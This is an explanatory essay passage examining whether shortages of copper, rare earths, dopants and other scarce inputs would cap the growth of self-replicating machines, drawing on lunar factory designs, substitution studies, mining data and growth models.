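Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has designed a self-replicating machine for the Moon with a similarly short list of materials. He would bring salt from Earth for the chemical processing and reuse it. Salt is about 60% chlorine, one of the elements that the NASA team found scarce in lunar soil. At the NASA factory's rate of digging, a year's work would yield only enough chlorine for about 160 kilograms of salt.

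Reusing the salt lets one machine keep working with a small supply, but it doesn't provide salt for the next machine. If each machine needs one tonne in circulation and Earth has sent ten tonnes, ten machines can process soil at the same time. They can produce metal for years if they lose very little salt, but an eleventh machine has to wait for another delivery or for one of the others to stop. Recycled phosphorus limits the algae in a lake in the same way. Exponential growth would require more salt from Earth or a way to extract enough chlorine on the Moon.

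### A metallurgist's objections

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) argues that people who write about self-replicating machines underestimate how hard it is to turn rock into parts. The paper is about spacecraft that would land on asteroids and copy themselves, but much of its criticism also applies to a lunar factory.

Wire insulation is his simplest example. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil and gas, whose carbon was concentrated by living things over hundreds of millions of years. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica can replace it, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating fine wires with them requires different processes. He asks whether there is a credible way to insulate wires and package semiconductors (enclose and connect the chips) using only inorganic materials.

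Marinko also considers the chips themselves a serious obstacle, since a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialized inputs. Furnaces raise a similar problem because their heat-resistant linings must be made in a furnace. He knows of no study that works through these circular dependencies with process flowsheets, which would specify the inputs and outputs of each step.

In the comments below the article, one reader suggested insulating wires with silica or melted asteroid soil, keeping voltages low, and spacing the wires further apart. Another asked why the insulation had to be inorganic. Some asteroids contain carbon and water, from which a machine could make methane and then ordinary plastics.

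The second reply is persuasive for an asteroid rich in carbon, but less so for the Moon, where the NASA factory would get 387 kilograms of carbon a year. All of that carbon would make about 450 kilograms of polyethylene, a common plastic, or less than half a per cent of the factory's mass. That might be enough for thin coatings on wires, but the steel and the chemical processes also need carbon.

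Nobody had a comparable answer for semiconductors. A reader who was otherwise optimistic about making things in space called them by far the biggest hurdle, and thought chip-making would need a better process. Silicon makes up about a fifth of lunar soil, but a factory that can't make chips has no local supply of an essential input. Under the law of the minimum, no amount of silicon will then produce a complete copy.

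The NASA study tried to design a lunar factory with full closure. Marinko is less fair to it when he writes that it assumed 90 to 96% closure, because it took those figures from earlier work on factories that did not copy themselves. The study also set out chemical reactions for extracting and recycling many of the factory's materials, and gave a flowsheet for the acid process. But it did not balance the quantities across the whole factory, so his main complaint is still correct. One reader said he saw no problem with drawing up flowsheets for iron, silicon and plastics, but did not provide any.

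## Copper, rare earths and dopants

A self-replicating machine might need copper by the tonne, rare earths by the kilogram and dopants by the milligram. Under the law of the minimum, a lack of any one of them could stop the machine from copying itself, unless another material can do the same job. Common materials can usually replace copper and rare earths, though the wires will be thicker and the motors heavier. Dopants are easy to find, but they work only in silicon that contains almost nothing else.

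### Copper

Copper's main job is to carry electric current with little loss, and how much of it a machine needs depends heavily on the design. If a cable has length $L$ and resistance $R$, and its metal has density $d$ and resistivity $\rho$ (a measure of how strongly the metal opposes a current), the cable's mass is

$$m = \frac{d\,\rho\,L^2}{R}$$

NASA's lunar factory would have run on about 2 megawatts of solar power, according to *The Machine to End All Machines* (Ellery, 2018). Sending that power 100 metres at 1,000 volts, with 1% lost as heat in the cable, would need about 1.2 tonnes of copper for the outgoing and return wires together, a little over 1% of the factory's 100 tonnes. At 2,000 volts the current halves, so the cable can have four times the resistance for the same loss, and 0.3 tonnes is enough. But higher voltage needs better insulation, which Marinko thought would be hard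 to make without plastics.

Aluminium could replace all the copper in this cable. It has about 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section for the same resistance. But copper is about 3.3 times as heavy for the same volume, as Reuters notes, so the thicker aluminium wire weighs half as much. The factory would need 0.6 tonnes of aluminium, and its lunar soil would yield 253 tonnes a year.

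Copper makes up less than 0.01% of the Earth's crust, compared with about 8% for aluminium, but it is still far from running out. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes. Reserves are the part of the identified copper that miners could extract at a profit today. Geologists have identified about 1.5 billion tonnes in the ground and estimate that another 3.5 billion are undiscovered.

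Power companies already use aluminium wherever cable thickness matters little. In China, it accounts for more than 90% of new high-voltage overhead lines, according to Mysteel, a market-data firm. Mysteel also states that medium-voltage networks require copper, but utilities in other countries use aluminium cable at those voltages, so the requirement may reflect Chinese practice more than physical limits. Ferrari used aluminium and thinner cables to cut the weight of the wiring in one of its cars by 15 to 20%.

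The consultancy Wood Mackenzie makes a similar division in Engineering News' *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040* (2026), assigning overhead lines to aluminium, and substations and underground connections to copper. It argues that physical limits determine this division and that price changes the choice only in borderline cases. Elsewhere, it reports that copper costs more than 4.2 times as much as aluminium, but expects manufacturers to switch to aluminium more slowly than the market assumes, partly because redesign is expensive. Aluminium also forms an insulating oxide film and slowly deforms under pressure, so joints can loosen and overheat unless engineers design them for it.

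Copper is harder to replace in a compact motor, where the slots are too small for wire with 1.6 times the cross-section. Aluminium wire of the same thickness gives off 64% more heat at the same current. To keep the heat unchanged, the current must fall to $\sqrt{0.61}$, or 78%, of its former value. Torque (turning force) is roughly proportional to current in many motors, so the motor loses about a fifth of its torque unless the designer makes it bigger.

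Copper conducts heat about 1.7 times as well as aluminium, but other metals can often replace it for removing heat. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in car radiators and refrigeration tube, and titanium and steel in heat exchangers. In a radiator, the main resistance to heat flow is between the metal and the air, so a more conductive metal helps little. Copper has a real advantage where a lot of heat must leave a small area, as on top of a processor.

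Most modern chips also use copper for their internal wiring. Chip makers used aluminium until the late 1990s, then switched because copper has less resistance and because a strong current gradually pushes aluminium atoms out of place until the wire breaks. Ten layers of wiring, each a micrometre thick and half copper, contain only about 4.5 milligrams of copper over a square centimetre, so one kilogram would wire roughly 200,000 chips of that size. A machine with no local copper could therefore use aluminium for its cables and import copper for its chips, or accept slower chips with aluminium wiring.

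### Rare earths

The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and most of their commercial value comes from permanent magnets. The strongest common type has two atoms of neodymium and one of boron for every 14 of iron. By mass that is about 27% neodymium, 72% iron and 1% boron. Magnet makers often replace some of the neodymium with praseodymium, and add dysprosium or terbium so the magnet stays magnetized when hot.

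An electric car's motor contains 1 to 3 kilograms of these magnets, according to *EV Motor Supply Chains Shift Away From Rare Earth Reliance* (Shiraguppi, 2025). At 27% neodymium, that is 0.3 to 0.8 kilograms of the metal. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimates 1 to 2 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium combined, plus 50 to 200 grams of dysprosium. That much neodymium and praseodymium would require 4 to 7 kilograms of magnets, which is above Shiraguppi's range. Motor designs vary, and the higher estimate may include metal that factories lose when cutting magnets to shape.

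Despite their name, many rare earths are not especially rare. USGS's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* puts cerium at 60 parts per million of the Earth's crust, about the same as copper. Neodymium is at roughly 40, dysprosium at roughly 5, and the scarcest, thulium and lutetium, at about 0.5. World reserves exceed 85 million tonnes, counted as oxides, but *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) notes that deposits rich enough to mine are less common than for most other minerals.

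Once miners find a deposit, they still have to separate the metals from one another. The standard method is to shake a watery solution of rare earths with an organic liquid that takes up some of them slightly more readily than others. If each stage improves the ratio between two neighbouring rare earths by a factor of 1.5, an equal mixture needs about 17 stages to make one of them 99.9% pure, because $1.5^{17}$ is about 1,000. Getting the other one equally pure takes 17 more. If each stage improved the ratio tenfold, three would be enough. Real plants need dozens to hundreds of stages, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), because an ore contains many rare earths and the plants separate them less efficiently than in this calculation. Magnet makers avoid one of the separations by using neodymium and praseodymium as a mixture.

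Crustal abundance explains little of the difference in price between rare earths. In 2025 a kilogram of cerium oxide cost $1.71 and a kilogram of neodymium oxide $73, though neodymium is only slightly less common. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists dysprosium oxide at $239 per kilogram. Cerium and neodymium occur in the same ores, so anyone who mines neodymium also gets cerium, usually more than they can use. A self-replicating machine would likewise have to separate and discard the metals it did not need.

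Even so, gathering the rare earths for each machine takes little work. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would raise the price of a car by only 0.1%, so rare earths account for about 0.05% of it. If price is a fair guide to effort, then $qc$, the work of gathering the scarce input for one unit of machine, is about 0.05% of the work of building the rest today, and would be about 0.2% if $c$ were four times its present value. Rare earths would then barely slow a population that could mine and refine them. A complete loss of supply can still stop production, and some car factories had to halt in 2025 when magnets failed to arrive.

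### Motors without rare earths

If a machine uses neodymium only in its motor magnets, replacing them with neodymium-free substitutes eliminates its need for the element, whereas replacing ferredoxin saves a cell at most 40% of its iron.

A motor works by the pull between its fixed part, the stator, and its turning part, the rotor. A permanent magnet gives the rotor a magnetic field without using any power. The alternatives each lose something, at least by the usual comparison with a neodymium-magnet motor:

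| Motor | How the rotor works | Torque and mass | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | The stator's changing field drives currents through copper or aluminium bars | Heavier for the same torque | Usually lower, because the currents heat the rotor |
| Synchronous reluctance | Shaped iron turns to line up with the stator's field | Heavier for the same torque | Usually lower, but often better than induction |
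| Wound-field | A coil carries current from an outside supply | The coil and its supply add mass | Can be higher at some speeds |
| Ferrite magnets | Magnets of iron oxide with strontium or barium | Larger and heavier magnets | Poor in compact motors |
| Iron-nitride magnets | Magnets of iron and nitrogen | Similar in theory | Unproven in large motors |

Induction motors are the oldest and best-tested option, and they powered Tesla's early Model S cars. Reluctance motors have no magnets or rotor windings. *Engineering Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Next-Generation Electricity Systems* (2026), a review, finds that reluctance motors increasingly beat induction motors on efficiency in fans, pumps and mills. Extra mass matters little in those machines because they stay in one place.

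*Investigation of Wound Field Synchronous Machines using Soft Magnetic Composites* (2026) describes an optimised wound-field motor, with parts of pressed iron powder, that was substantially more efficient than a reference magnet motor at both 70 and 130 kilometres per hour. One likely reason is that a motor needs a weaker rotor field at high speed. A wound-field motor can reduce the current in its rotor coil, while a magnet motor has to use current to oppose its own magnets. However, the comparison covers only two steady speeds, and the design replaces about a kilogram of rare earths with extra copper or aluminium for the rotor coil.

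These results seem inconsistent with the IEA's claim that rare earth motors use about 20 to 40% less energy than ordinary motors. Replacing a motor that is 90% efficient could save at most 10% of its electricity, because that is all it wastes. The claim can hold only for motors that are much less efficient, such as many small ones.

Ferrite magnets are a cheap, mature technology. Engineers compare magnets by energy product, the magnetic energy that a given volume can supply to the gap between rotor and stator. The IEA gives 3 to 5 megagauss-oersteds for ferrite and about 30 to 45 for neodymium magnets with little or no dysprosium. A ferrite magnet therefore needs about ten times the volume to supply the same energy. Ferrite is about two thirds as dense as the neodymium material, so replacing 2 kilograms of neodymium magnet takes about 13 kilograms of ferrite.

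Those 13 kilograms contain about 1 kilogram of strontium, which is roughly ten times as common in the crust as neodymium. In practice, designers reduce the extra mass by shaping the rotor so that it also produces reluctance torque. The research firm IDTechEx thinks a well-designed ferrite motor could suit some less powerful vehicles.

Iron nitride would be a much better substitute if it worked as theory suggests. Its energy product could reach 35 to 40, and it contains only iron and nitrogen. But *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) notes that all known iron nitrides are metastable, meaning that they persist only because the change to a more stable form is slow. They break down at too low a temperature for some of the heat treatments that improve other magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics has started building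 a factory for iron nitride magnets in Minnesota, but the IEA still places the technology between the laboratory and pilot stages.

Engineers can also use rare earths more sparingly, as cells do with scarce iron. A hot magnet starts to demagnetize at the surfaces of its crystal grains, so manufacturers can concentrate dysprosium there and leave it out of the middle. Wind turbines with a gearbox can use as little as a tenth as much rare earth material as those without one. Japan redesigned motors and hard disk drives after a supply shock in 2010, and its total rare earth demand is still nearly 30% below that year's level.

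### Dopants

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly because nearly all its outer electrons stay in the bonds between atoms. Each silicon atom has four of these electrons. A boron atom has three, so when it takes a silicon atom's place it leaves a gap, called a hole, which can move through the crystal and carry current. A phosphorus atom has five, and the spare electron can also move and carry current. Transistors, the switches in a chip, combine regions with holes and regions with spare electrons.

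A typical concentration is $10^{16}$ boron atoms per cubic centimetre. The same volume holds about $5 \times 10^{22}$ silicon atoms, so there is one boron atom for every five million of silicon. A boron atom has a mass of 10.8 units, and $6.02 \times 10^{23}$ units make a gram, so the boron in one cubic centimetre weighs

$$\frac{10^{16} \times 10.8}{6.02 \times 10^{23}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{grams}$$

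A cubic centimetre of silicon weighs 2.33 grams, so the boron works out at about 0.08 grams per tonne of silicon. Some regions of a transistor need ten thousand times this concentration, but they are usually less than a micrometre thick.

Doping silicon takes so little boron that almost any soil could supply it. Even a tonne of lunar soil, which the NASA team found short of boron, contains enough to dope about 60 tonnes of silicon.

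The dopants have substitutes too. Gallium can replace boron, and chip makers routinely use arsenic instead of phosphorus. Water breaks arsenic's bonds in DNA, but a silicon crystal contains no water. To replace phosphorus there, an atom mainly needs five outer electrons and roughly the right size.

### When too much also does harm

Liebig's law treats an excess as harmless. In 1911 the American zoologist Victor Shelford proposed a broader rule, now called the law of tolerance. Under this rule, an organism has a minimum, an optimum and a maximum for each condition it lives in, and it fails below the minimum or above the maximum. Sugar maples, for example, need warmth to grow but cannot tolerate average monthly highs much above 24 to 27 °C.

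If $x_j$ is the concentration of substance $j$, the two laws set different conditions for growth:

$$\text{Liebig: } x_j \ge L_j \qquad\qquad \text{Shelford: } L_j \le x_j \le U_j$$

Nutrients can have an upper limit $U_j$ too. Algae need traces of copper, but larger amounts kill them, so lake managers use copper sulphate to control algae. Plants need boron, but for many of them slightly more than they need is toxic.

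Silicon has a very narrow range of tolerance for other elements. With too little boron, it conducts too poorly, and with too much, the transistor won't switch properly. Most other elements are unnecessary and harmful above tiny amounts, so chip-grade silicon is typically at least 99.9999999% pure. Copper atoms move quickly through silicon and can ruin transistors. Chip makers therefore line copper wires with a barrier that keeps the metal out of the crystal.

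Silicon straight from a furnace is only about 98 or 99% pure. If it contains 20 parts per million of boron by mass, a plausible amount, its boron concentration is about 260 times that in the example above. Manufacturers would have to remove more than 99.6% of that boron before they could add the right amount.

Some impurities are easy to remove by melting the silicon and letting it freeze slowly, because they tend to stay in the liquid. Under ideal conditions, the first silicon to freeze has less than a hundred-thousandth of the melt's concentration of iron, but about 80% of its concentration of boron. Cutting boron 260-fold this way would take about 25 rounds of melting and freezing, keeping only the first part of each batch to freeze. An engineer can add phosphorus to offset the electrical effect of some of the excess boron, but both kinds of atom then impede the current.

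Most manufacturers therefore turn the silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32 °C. They distil it to leave the impurities behind, then react the vapour with hydrogen on hot rods, where pure silicon builds up. Trichlorosilane contains about 3.8 kilograms of chlorine for each kilogram of silicon. On the Moon, the NASA factory would collect 95 kilograms of chlorine in a year, enough to convert 25 kilograms of silicon at a time. If it completed a batch every day and recovered all the chlorine, it could purify about 9 tonnes a year. Real plants convert only part of the vapour on each pass and lose some chlorine, so the factory would purify less than this.

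### Purification as the scarce input

The minimum formula can include an upper limit on impurities by counting purification as one of the inputs. Suppose each copy of a machine needs 5 kilograms of chip-grade silicon, and its site has the following supplies:

| Input | Supply | Needed per copy | Copies it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude silicon | 100 tonnes | 5 kg | 20,000 |
| Boron | 1 gram | 0.4 milligrams | 2,500 |
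| Purification | 10 kg a year | 5 kg | 2 a year |

One gram of boron would last more than a thousand years at this rate. More boron or crude silicon would not increase growth, but a second purifier would double it.

Machines that can build purifiers can raise this limit as they multiply, so purification would only slow their growth. But if a purifier has even one part that the machines can't make, the rate at which that part is imported limits their growth.

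Present-day industry suggests that such parts exist. The IEA reports that, outside China, companies refining ultra-pure gallium and making chips from compounds such as gallium arsenide rely on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers. This evidence is indirect, since gallium is not silicon and the market may be too small to support more suppliers. Still, it fits the idea that the know-how and equipment for purifying an element can be scarcer than the element.

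### Whether common materials can replace the rest

In *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), H. E. Goeller and the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials with little loss in its standard of living, provided it had enough energy. It would rely mainly on iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastics. Goeller and Weinberg made exceptions for fossil fuels, for phosphorus and for a few trace elements needed in farming.

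Graedel, Harper and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Materials Basis of Modern Society* (2015). They assessed how well the best available substitute would perform in each major use of 62 metals and metalloids (elements such as silicon, with some properties of metals). None had an excellent substitute in all its major uses. For a dozen, the substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist.

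Both can be right, because Graedel and colleagues asked how well a substitute does a particular job, while Goeller and Weinberg asked how much society as a whole would lose. Suppose a 100-tonne self-replicating machine contains 5 tonnes of neodymium-magnet motors, and motors without rare earths weigh twice as much for the same torque. The new motors are poor substitutes, but they make the whole machine only 5% heavier. If the work of building a copy rises in proportion, a doubling time of 69 days becomes 72.

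The argument fails where a job requires a minimum level of performance. A mining robot can carry a motor twice as heavy, but a small aircraft with the same motor might be unable to fly. Losses can also add up if heavier motors need a stronger frame, which in turn needs bigger motors. Goeller and Weinberg's claim is therefore most convincing for a machine that stays on the ground and has plenty of energy and time.

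Ellery's lunar machine takes substitution about as far as any proposal has. The materials he plans to use include iron, silicon, glass, nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium, but not copper or rare earths. He also avoids doped silicon by computing with vacuum tubes, which control a current of electrons in a vacuum that the Moon already provides.

For computing, however, tubes perform far worse than transistors. If each tube weighed 10 grams, a billion of them would weigh 10,000 tonnes, a hundred times as much as the whole NASA seed factory, and a modern processor has many billions of transistors. The first commercial microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300, and the same number of tubes would weigh only 23 kilograms. Whether tubes can replace chips therefore depends on how much computing a machine needs to run a mine, a refinery and a workshop. Ellery has not yet shown that a set of tubes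 light enough to copy could do it.

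## Whether the law would hold back a self-replicating machine

The argument that a shortage would stop a self-replicating machine has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any machine capable enough to copy itself needs some scarce element.
2. No other material can replace that element at a tolerable cost.
3. The supply of the element cannot grow as fast as the machines.
4. Growth therefore has a cap, however abundant bulk feedstock and energy are.

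The conclusion follows if the supply is a fixed stock, which does cap growth. If the supply keeps growing, but more slowly than the machines could, the shortage only delays them. For example, machines whose copper supply grows by 3% a year can also grow by 3% a year, but they will reach a given size later than they otherwise would. The argument therefore depends on whether the third premise means that the supply is finite or only that it grows slowly.

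The first premise is plausible but weaker than it looks. A machine that uses chips needs dopants, but in such small amounts that almost any soil holds enough. Lackner and Wendt's desert machines would use only ten common elements, but nobody has shown that so few elements are enough to build every part.

The second premise looks false for most of the copper and rare earths in a machine, since aluminium wire and magnet-free motors can replace them, though the replacements may be larger or heavier. Phosphorus is a clear example of an irreplaceable element in biology, as arsenic could not replace it in DNA. The closest equivalent in machines is the chip, but silicon is common, and the scarce input is the equipment for purifying it and building circuits.

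The remaining premise, the third, depends on how fast the machines grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy that reinvested all its output could double in about a year with present-day production methods. The estimate is based on US government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

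### How fast mines have expanded

No major metal's output has doubled every year for long. The table compares USGS's estimates for 1994 with its estimates for 2025, from *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026). The lithium figure for 1994 excludes the United States.

| Metal | Output in 1994 (tonnes) | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare earths | 64,500 | 390,000 | 12 years |
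| Lithium | 6,100 | 290,000 | 5.6 years |

Copper output is growing even more slowly. USGS puts mine output at about 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. GlobalData's *Global Copper Mining Market Analysis* gives growth of 0.8% for 2025 and forecasts 2.3% for 2026. At 2.3% a year, output would take about 30 years to double.

But these rates also reflect how much metal people wanted to buy. Lithium output grew by 31% in 2025, according to USGS, because battery makers needed more of it. At that rate, output would double in 2.6 years. Copper miners have never had customers whose needs doubled every year. So although mining has never grown as fast as the third premise requires, the record doesn't rule out that it could.

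Mines also have limiting inputs. The Northern Miner's *RANKED* reports a shortage of sulfuric acid, which miners use in about a fifth of copper production. The ten largest copper mines, many of them decades old, supply more than a fifth of the world's mined copper, so a problem at a single site can affect the whole market. Better technology might help, and Vespignani and Smyth (2024) argue that miners can use AI at every stage of their work, but AI would not shorten every step, since someone still has to dig the shafts and build the plant.

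### Mines that take years to open

A new mine commonly takes more than ten years from the discovery of a deposit to the first ore. Exploration, permits and finance account for much of that time, and construction for perhaps two or three years. If the machines double every year, their population will grow eightfold during three years of construction, so miners would have to start building mines now for eight times as many machines as exist today.

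The earlier formula for a population that gathers its own supply can include this wait. Suppose that a tonne of machine takes $a$ years of work apart from gathering the scarce input, and that gathering takes $qc$ years of work, all of it $L$ years before the machines use the input. In a population growing at rate $r$, the need $L$ years from now is $e^{rL}$ times today's, so

$$\frac{1}{r} = a + qc\,e^{rL}$$

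The table uses $qc$ = 0.01 years. The rest of the machine takes one year of work per tonne in the middle column and none in the last column.

| Wait between mining work and delivery ($L$) | Doubling time with $a$ = 1 year | Doubling time with $a$ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4 months | 2.5 days |
| 3 years | 9.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 10 years | 17.6 months | 15.8 months |

Growth stays exponential in every row, so a long wait to open a mine slows growth but doesn't cap it. For machines that would otherwise double in eight months, a three-year wait adds only about a month to the doubling time. For machines that could otherwise double in days, the wait accounts for nearly all of the doubling time. However fast their factories became, they could not double much more often than twice a year until they could also open mines faster.

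The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because real miners spread their work over the years before a mine opens. But it is also optimistic in assuming that someone plans for the whole wait. If miners expanded only after the shortage appeared, the machines would stall until the new mines opened.

Binder's model includes similar delays for all buildings. If structures came into use two years after the economy paid for them, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from about 11 months to 17.

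### Metals that come with other metals

Some metals are mined only as by-products of others. Most gallium comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne. If the demand for gallium doubles, nobody mines twice as much bauxite, because gallium brings in only a tiny part of the revenue. More refineries can install equipment to recover gallium, but once every refinery has it, the supply can grow only as fast as aluminium production.

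Cobalt, which comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, has the same problem. Dysprosium has a similar one, because it occurs mixed with other rare earths in proportions that miners cannot choose. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that getting more of it could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted material.

Today this makes supply slow to respond to demand, but it would matter less to a population of machines that used the main metal as bulk feedstock. A tonne of aluminium takes at least 4 tonnes of bauxite, which contain about 200 grams of gallium. If refineries recovered only a tenth of that, they would produce 20 grams of gallium per tonne of aluminium, and the two supplies would grow together. Gallium would then limit growth only if the machines needed more than 20 grams per tonne of aluminium.

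If they did need more gallium, they could process extra bauxite for it alone. This would take far more work per gram, since the processing would no longer also supply aluminium, but it would not cap growth while there was bauxite left. Human miners rarely do this because no customer would pay the price. The extra work might still be tolerable for a machine that needed only a few grams.

### Ten doublings of copper

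Suppose self-replicating machines contain 1 million tonnes of copper in total, and their number doubles every year. After ten years they would contain 1,024 million tonnes, slightly more than the world's reserves of 980 million. In the tenth year they would need 512 million tonnes, or 22 times what the world's mines produced in 2025.

Long before the reserves ran out, mine output would severely slow the machines' growth without stopping it. If output stayed at 23 million tonnes a year and the machines received all of it, their growth would change from exponential to linear just after the fifth doubling, when they contained about 33 million tonnes. They would then take another 41 years, instead of 5, to reach the size of the reserves, or about 29 years if mine output grew by 2.3% a year.

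Reserves aren't a cap either, because they change with economic conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, describes them as the working inventory of mining companies. Known reserves would last more than 40 years at the present rate of mining, so companies have little reason to pay for much more exploration. Reserves also grow when the copper price rises or extraction gets cheaper, because more of the known rock becomes worth mining.

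The table shows how many doublings each larger estimate would allow, again starting from 1 million tonnes. The last row assumes 60 grams of copper per tonne of rock, the average for the crust.

| Copper | Amount (million tonnes) | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves | 980 | 9.9 |
| All identified copper still in the ground | 1,500 | 10.6 |
| Identified and undiscovered | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| Top kilometre of the Earth's land | 24,000,000 | 24.5 |

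Counting all the copper in the top kilometre of land, instead of only the reserves, multiplies the supply by about 24,000 but allows the machines fewer than 15 extra doublings. Copper therefore does cap their growth, and exponential growth would reach that cap within decades. But the same is true of iron and aluminium, so the cap doesn't establish what the argument was supposed to show, that a scarce element would stop the machines while iron and aluminium were still plentiful.

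Metal already mined would not help much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes, with nearly all of it still in use. The share in use is probably lower, since some copper lies in landfills or forgotten cables. Even if the machines took every tonne, including the copper in the world's buildings and power grids, they would gain less than one doubling beyond what the reserves allow.

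Today's economy already contains 800 million tonnes, so it has much less room to grow than the machines in this example. An economy ten times as large, built the same way, would contain about 8 billion tonnes, which is more than geologists expect to find in all deposits. Growing tenfold takes only 3.3 doublings.

### What thinner ore costs

Copper would run short gradually, as miners turned to poorer and poorer ore. Copper ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% today, so a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. Halving the grade again would double the ore needed per tonne, and with it most of the energy and equipment for mining and crushing. Smelting would take the same energy and equipment as before, because crushing plants turn both rich and poor ore into concentrate with a similar copper content.

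Between 2003 and 2013, ore grades in Chile's copper mines fell by a quarter and the mines' energy use rose by 46%.

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed that scarce metals occur in two forms, one much harder to extract than the other. In ordinary ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that miners can float or sift out of crushed rock. In common rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so miners would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. The change may come at a copper content of about 0.1%, below which extraction might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such jump in energy.

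Binder's model gives some idea of how this would affect growth. Binder multiplied the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc by up to 20 and recalculated the growth rate. The results fit the formula $1/(a + qc)$ almost exactly, so it can be used to extend them to larger equipment needs.

| Equipment needed for mining the four metals | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
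| As today | 0.788 | 10.6 months |
| 20 times | 0.751 | 11.1 months |
| 100 times (extrapolated) | 0.63 | 13 months |
| 1,000 times (extrapolated) | 0.22 | 38 months |

Even at a thousand times the cost, growth would continue, with a doubling time of about three years. This result is tentative because it goes 50 times beyond Binder's range and leaves out the extra energy for processing, but it does show how small a part of the economy these mines are today.

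The machines would have good reason to switch to aluminium before then. A kilogram of copper at the crust's average concentration is spread through nearly 17 tonnes of rock. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, puts the energy needed to break a kilogram of rock into its elements at about 10 megajoules. At that rate, extracting the copper would take about 167,000 megajoules, compared with 54 for smelting a kilogram of aluminium. Mining common rock for copper would make sense only if copper were extraordinarily difficult to replace.

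Gold and silver are a harder case. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and noted that electronics use a fair amount of gold. The commenter also expected people to use less as the price rose. A thinner layer or another metal may be enough for plating connectors, so a shortage would probably be another delay. But nobody has worked through every use.

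### The rare earth controls of 2025

The best recent test of losing a minor input came from politics rather than geology. In 2023 China banned the export of rare-earth refining technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 it announced export controls on seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Some car factories outside China had to halt production that year because magnets did not arrive.

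The list includes dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium, the main rare earth in those magnets. Dysprosium makes up only 2 to 4% of the mass of a heat-resistant magnet. The factories had steel, electricity and workers but still couldn't finish cars, which is what the law of the minimum predicts in the short run.

USGS estimates that mines produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and that China's output stayed at 270,000 tonnes. But the metals became less available to factories outside China, much as iron can be plentiful in the crust and unavailable to plankton. Mining more ore elsewhere would not have solved the problem quickly, because the missing step was often refining.

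How long such a shortage lasts depends on how fast people adjust. A factory can't redesign its motors as soon as magnets stop arriving, so the loss can stop a production line within months. Over several years, the same loss can lead to lasting reductions in how much of the scarce material manufacturers use, as it did in Japan after the supply shock of 2010.

In 2026, China still restricted exports to the United States of 14 minerals, including antimony and tungsten, according to USGS. These restrictions are a good model for a replicator that depends on imported vitamin parts, since a supplier can cut those off at any time. They are a weaker model for a replicator that mines and refines its own rare earths, because no government could stop it by refusing an export licence.

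### How machines differ from plankton

Plankton drift, so they can use only the iron that the water brings them. A machine that can travel and dig could mine iron and carry it to where it was needed, roughly as the research ships did for the plankton. The amount available to the machine would depend on how much work it did, and it could reach much more of the total supply.

Redesign is also faster than evolution. A diatom can replace an iron protein with a substitute only if it already has the gene for the substitute. Engineers can remove an element from a design that has always contained it, even before a shortage starts.

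Other differences make machines more vulnerable. Living things need perhaps 20 to 30 elements, while the NASA team's list of materials used in the United States had 84. Each additional essential input adds another chance of a shortage. If each input had a 99% chance of arriving when a factory needed it, independently of the rest, a machine with 20 essential inputs would have them all 82% of the time, and one with 84 would have them all 43% of the time. Companies keep stocks, so they have fewer interruptions than these figures suggest, but the stocks take work to build up.

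Machines also need purer materials. A cell's own proteins sort phosphate from arsenate, but chip makers need a separate industry to purify silicon, and each piece of that industry's equipment has essential inputs too. A cell carries all of its machinery and copies the whole set each time it divides, which no factory comes close to doing.

Digging, transport and redesign make it less likely that the amount of some element in the ground would cap the machines' growth. Long supply chains make delays and sudden stops more likely, and if the machines could not make some part at all, they could multiply only as fast as someone else supplied it.

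### One recipe for a varied landscape

A machine with a fixed recipe can also fail because the elements it needs are in different places. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* makes this objection to the idea that microscopic self-replicating machines could convert whole planets. The inner planets are mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. The outer layers of icy moons contain mainly hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. A machine designed to use the main elements of one would have only oxygen in plentiful supply on the other.

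Sending a different design to each planet would not solve the problem, because composition also varies within each planet. A machine matched to the average composition of Mars might land on a plain of nearly pure silica, and an identical machine might land on water ice near the pole.

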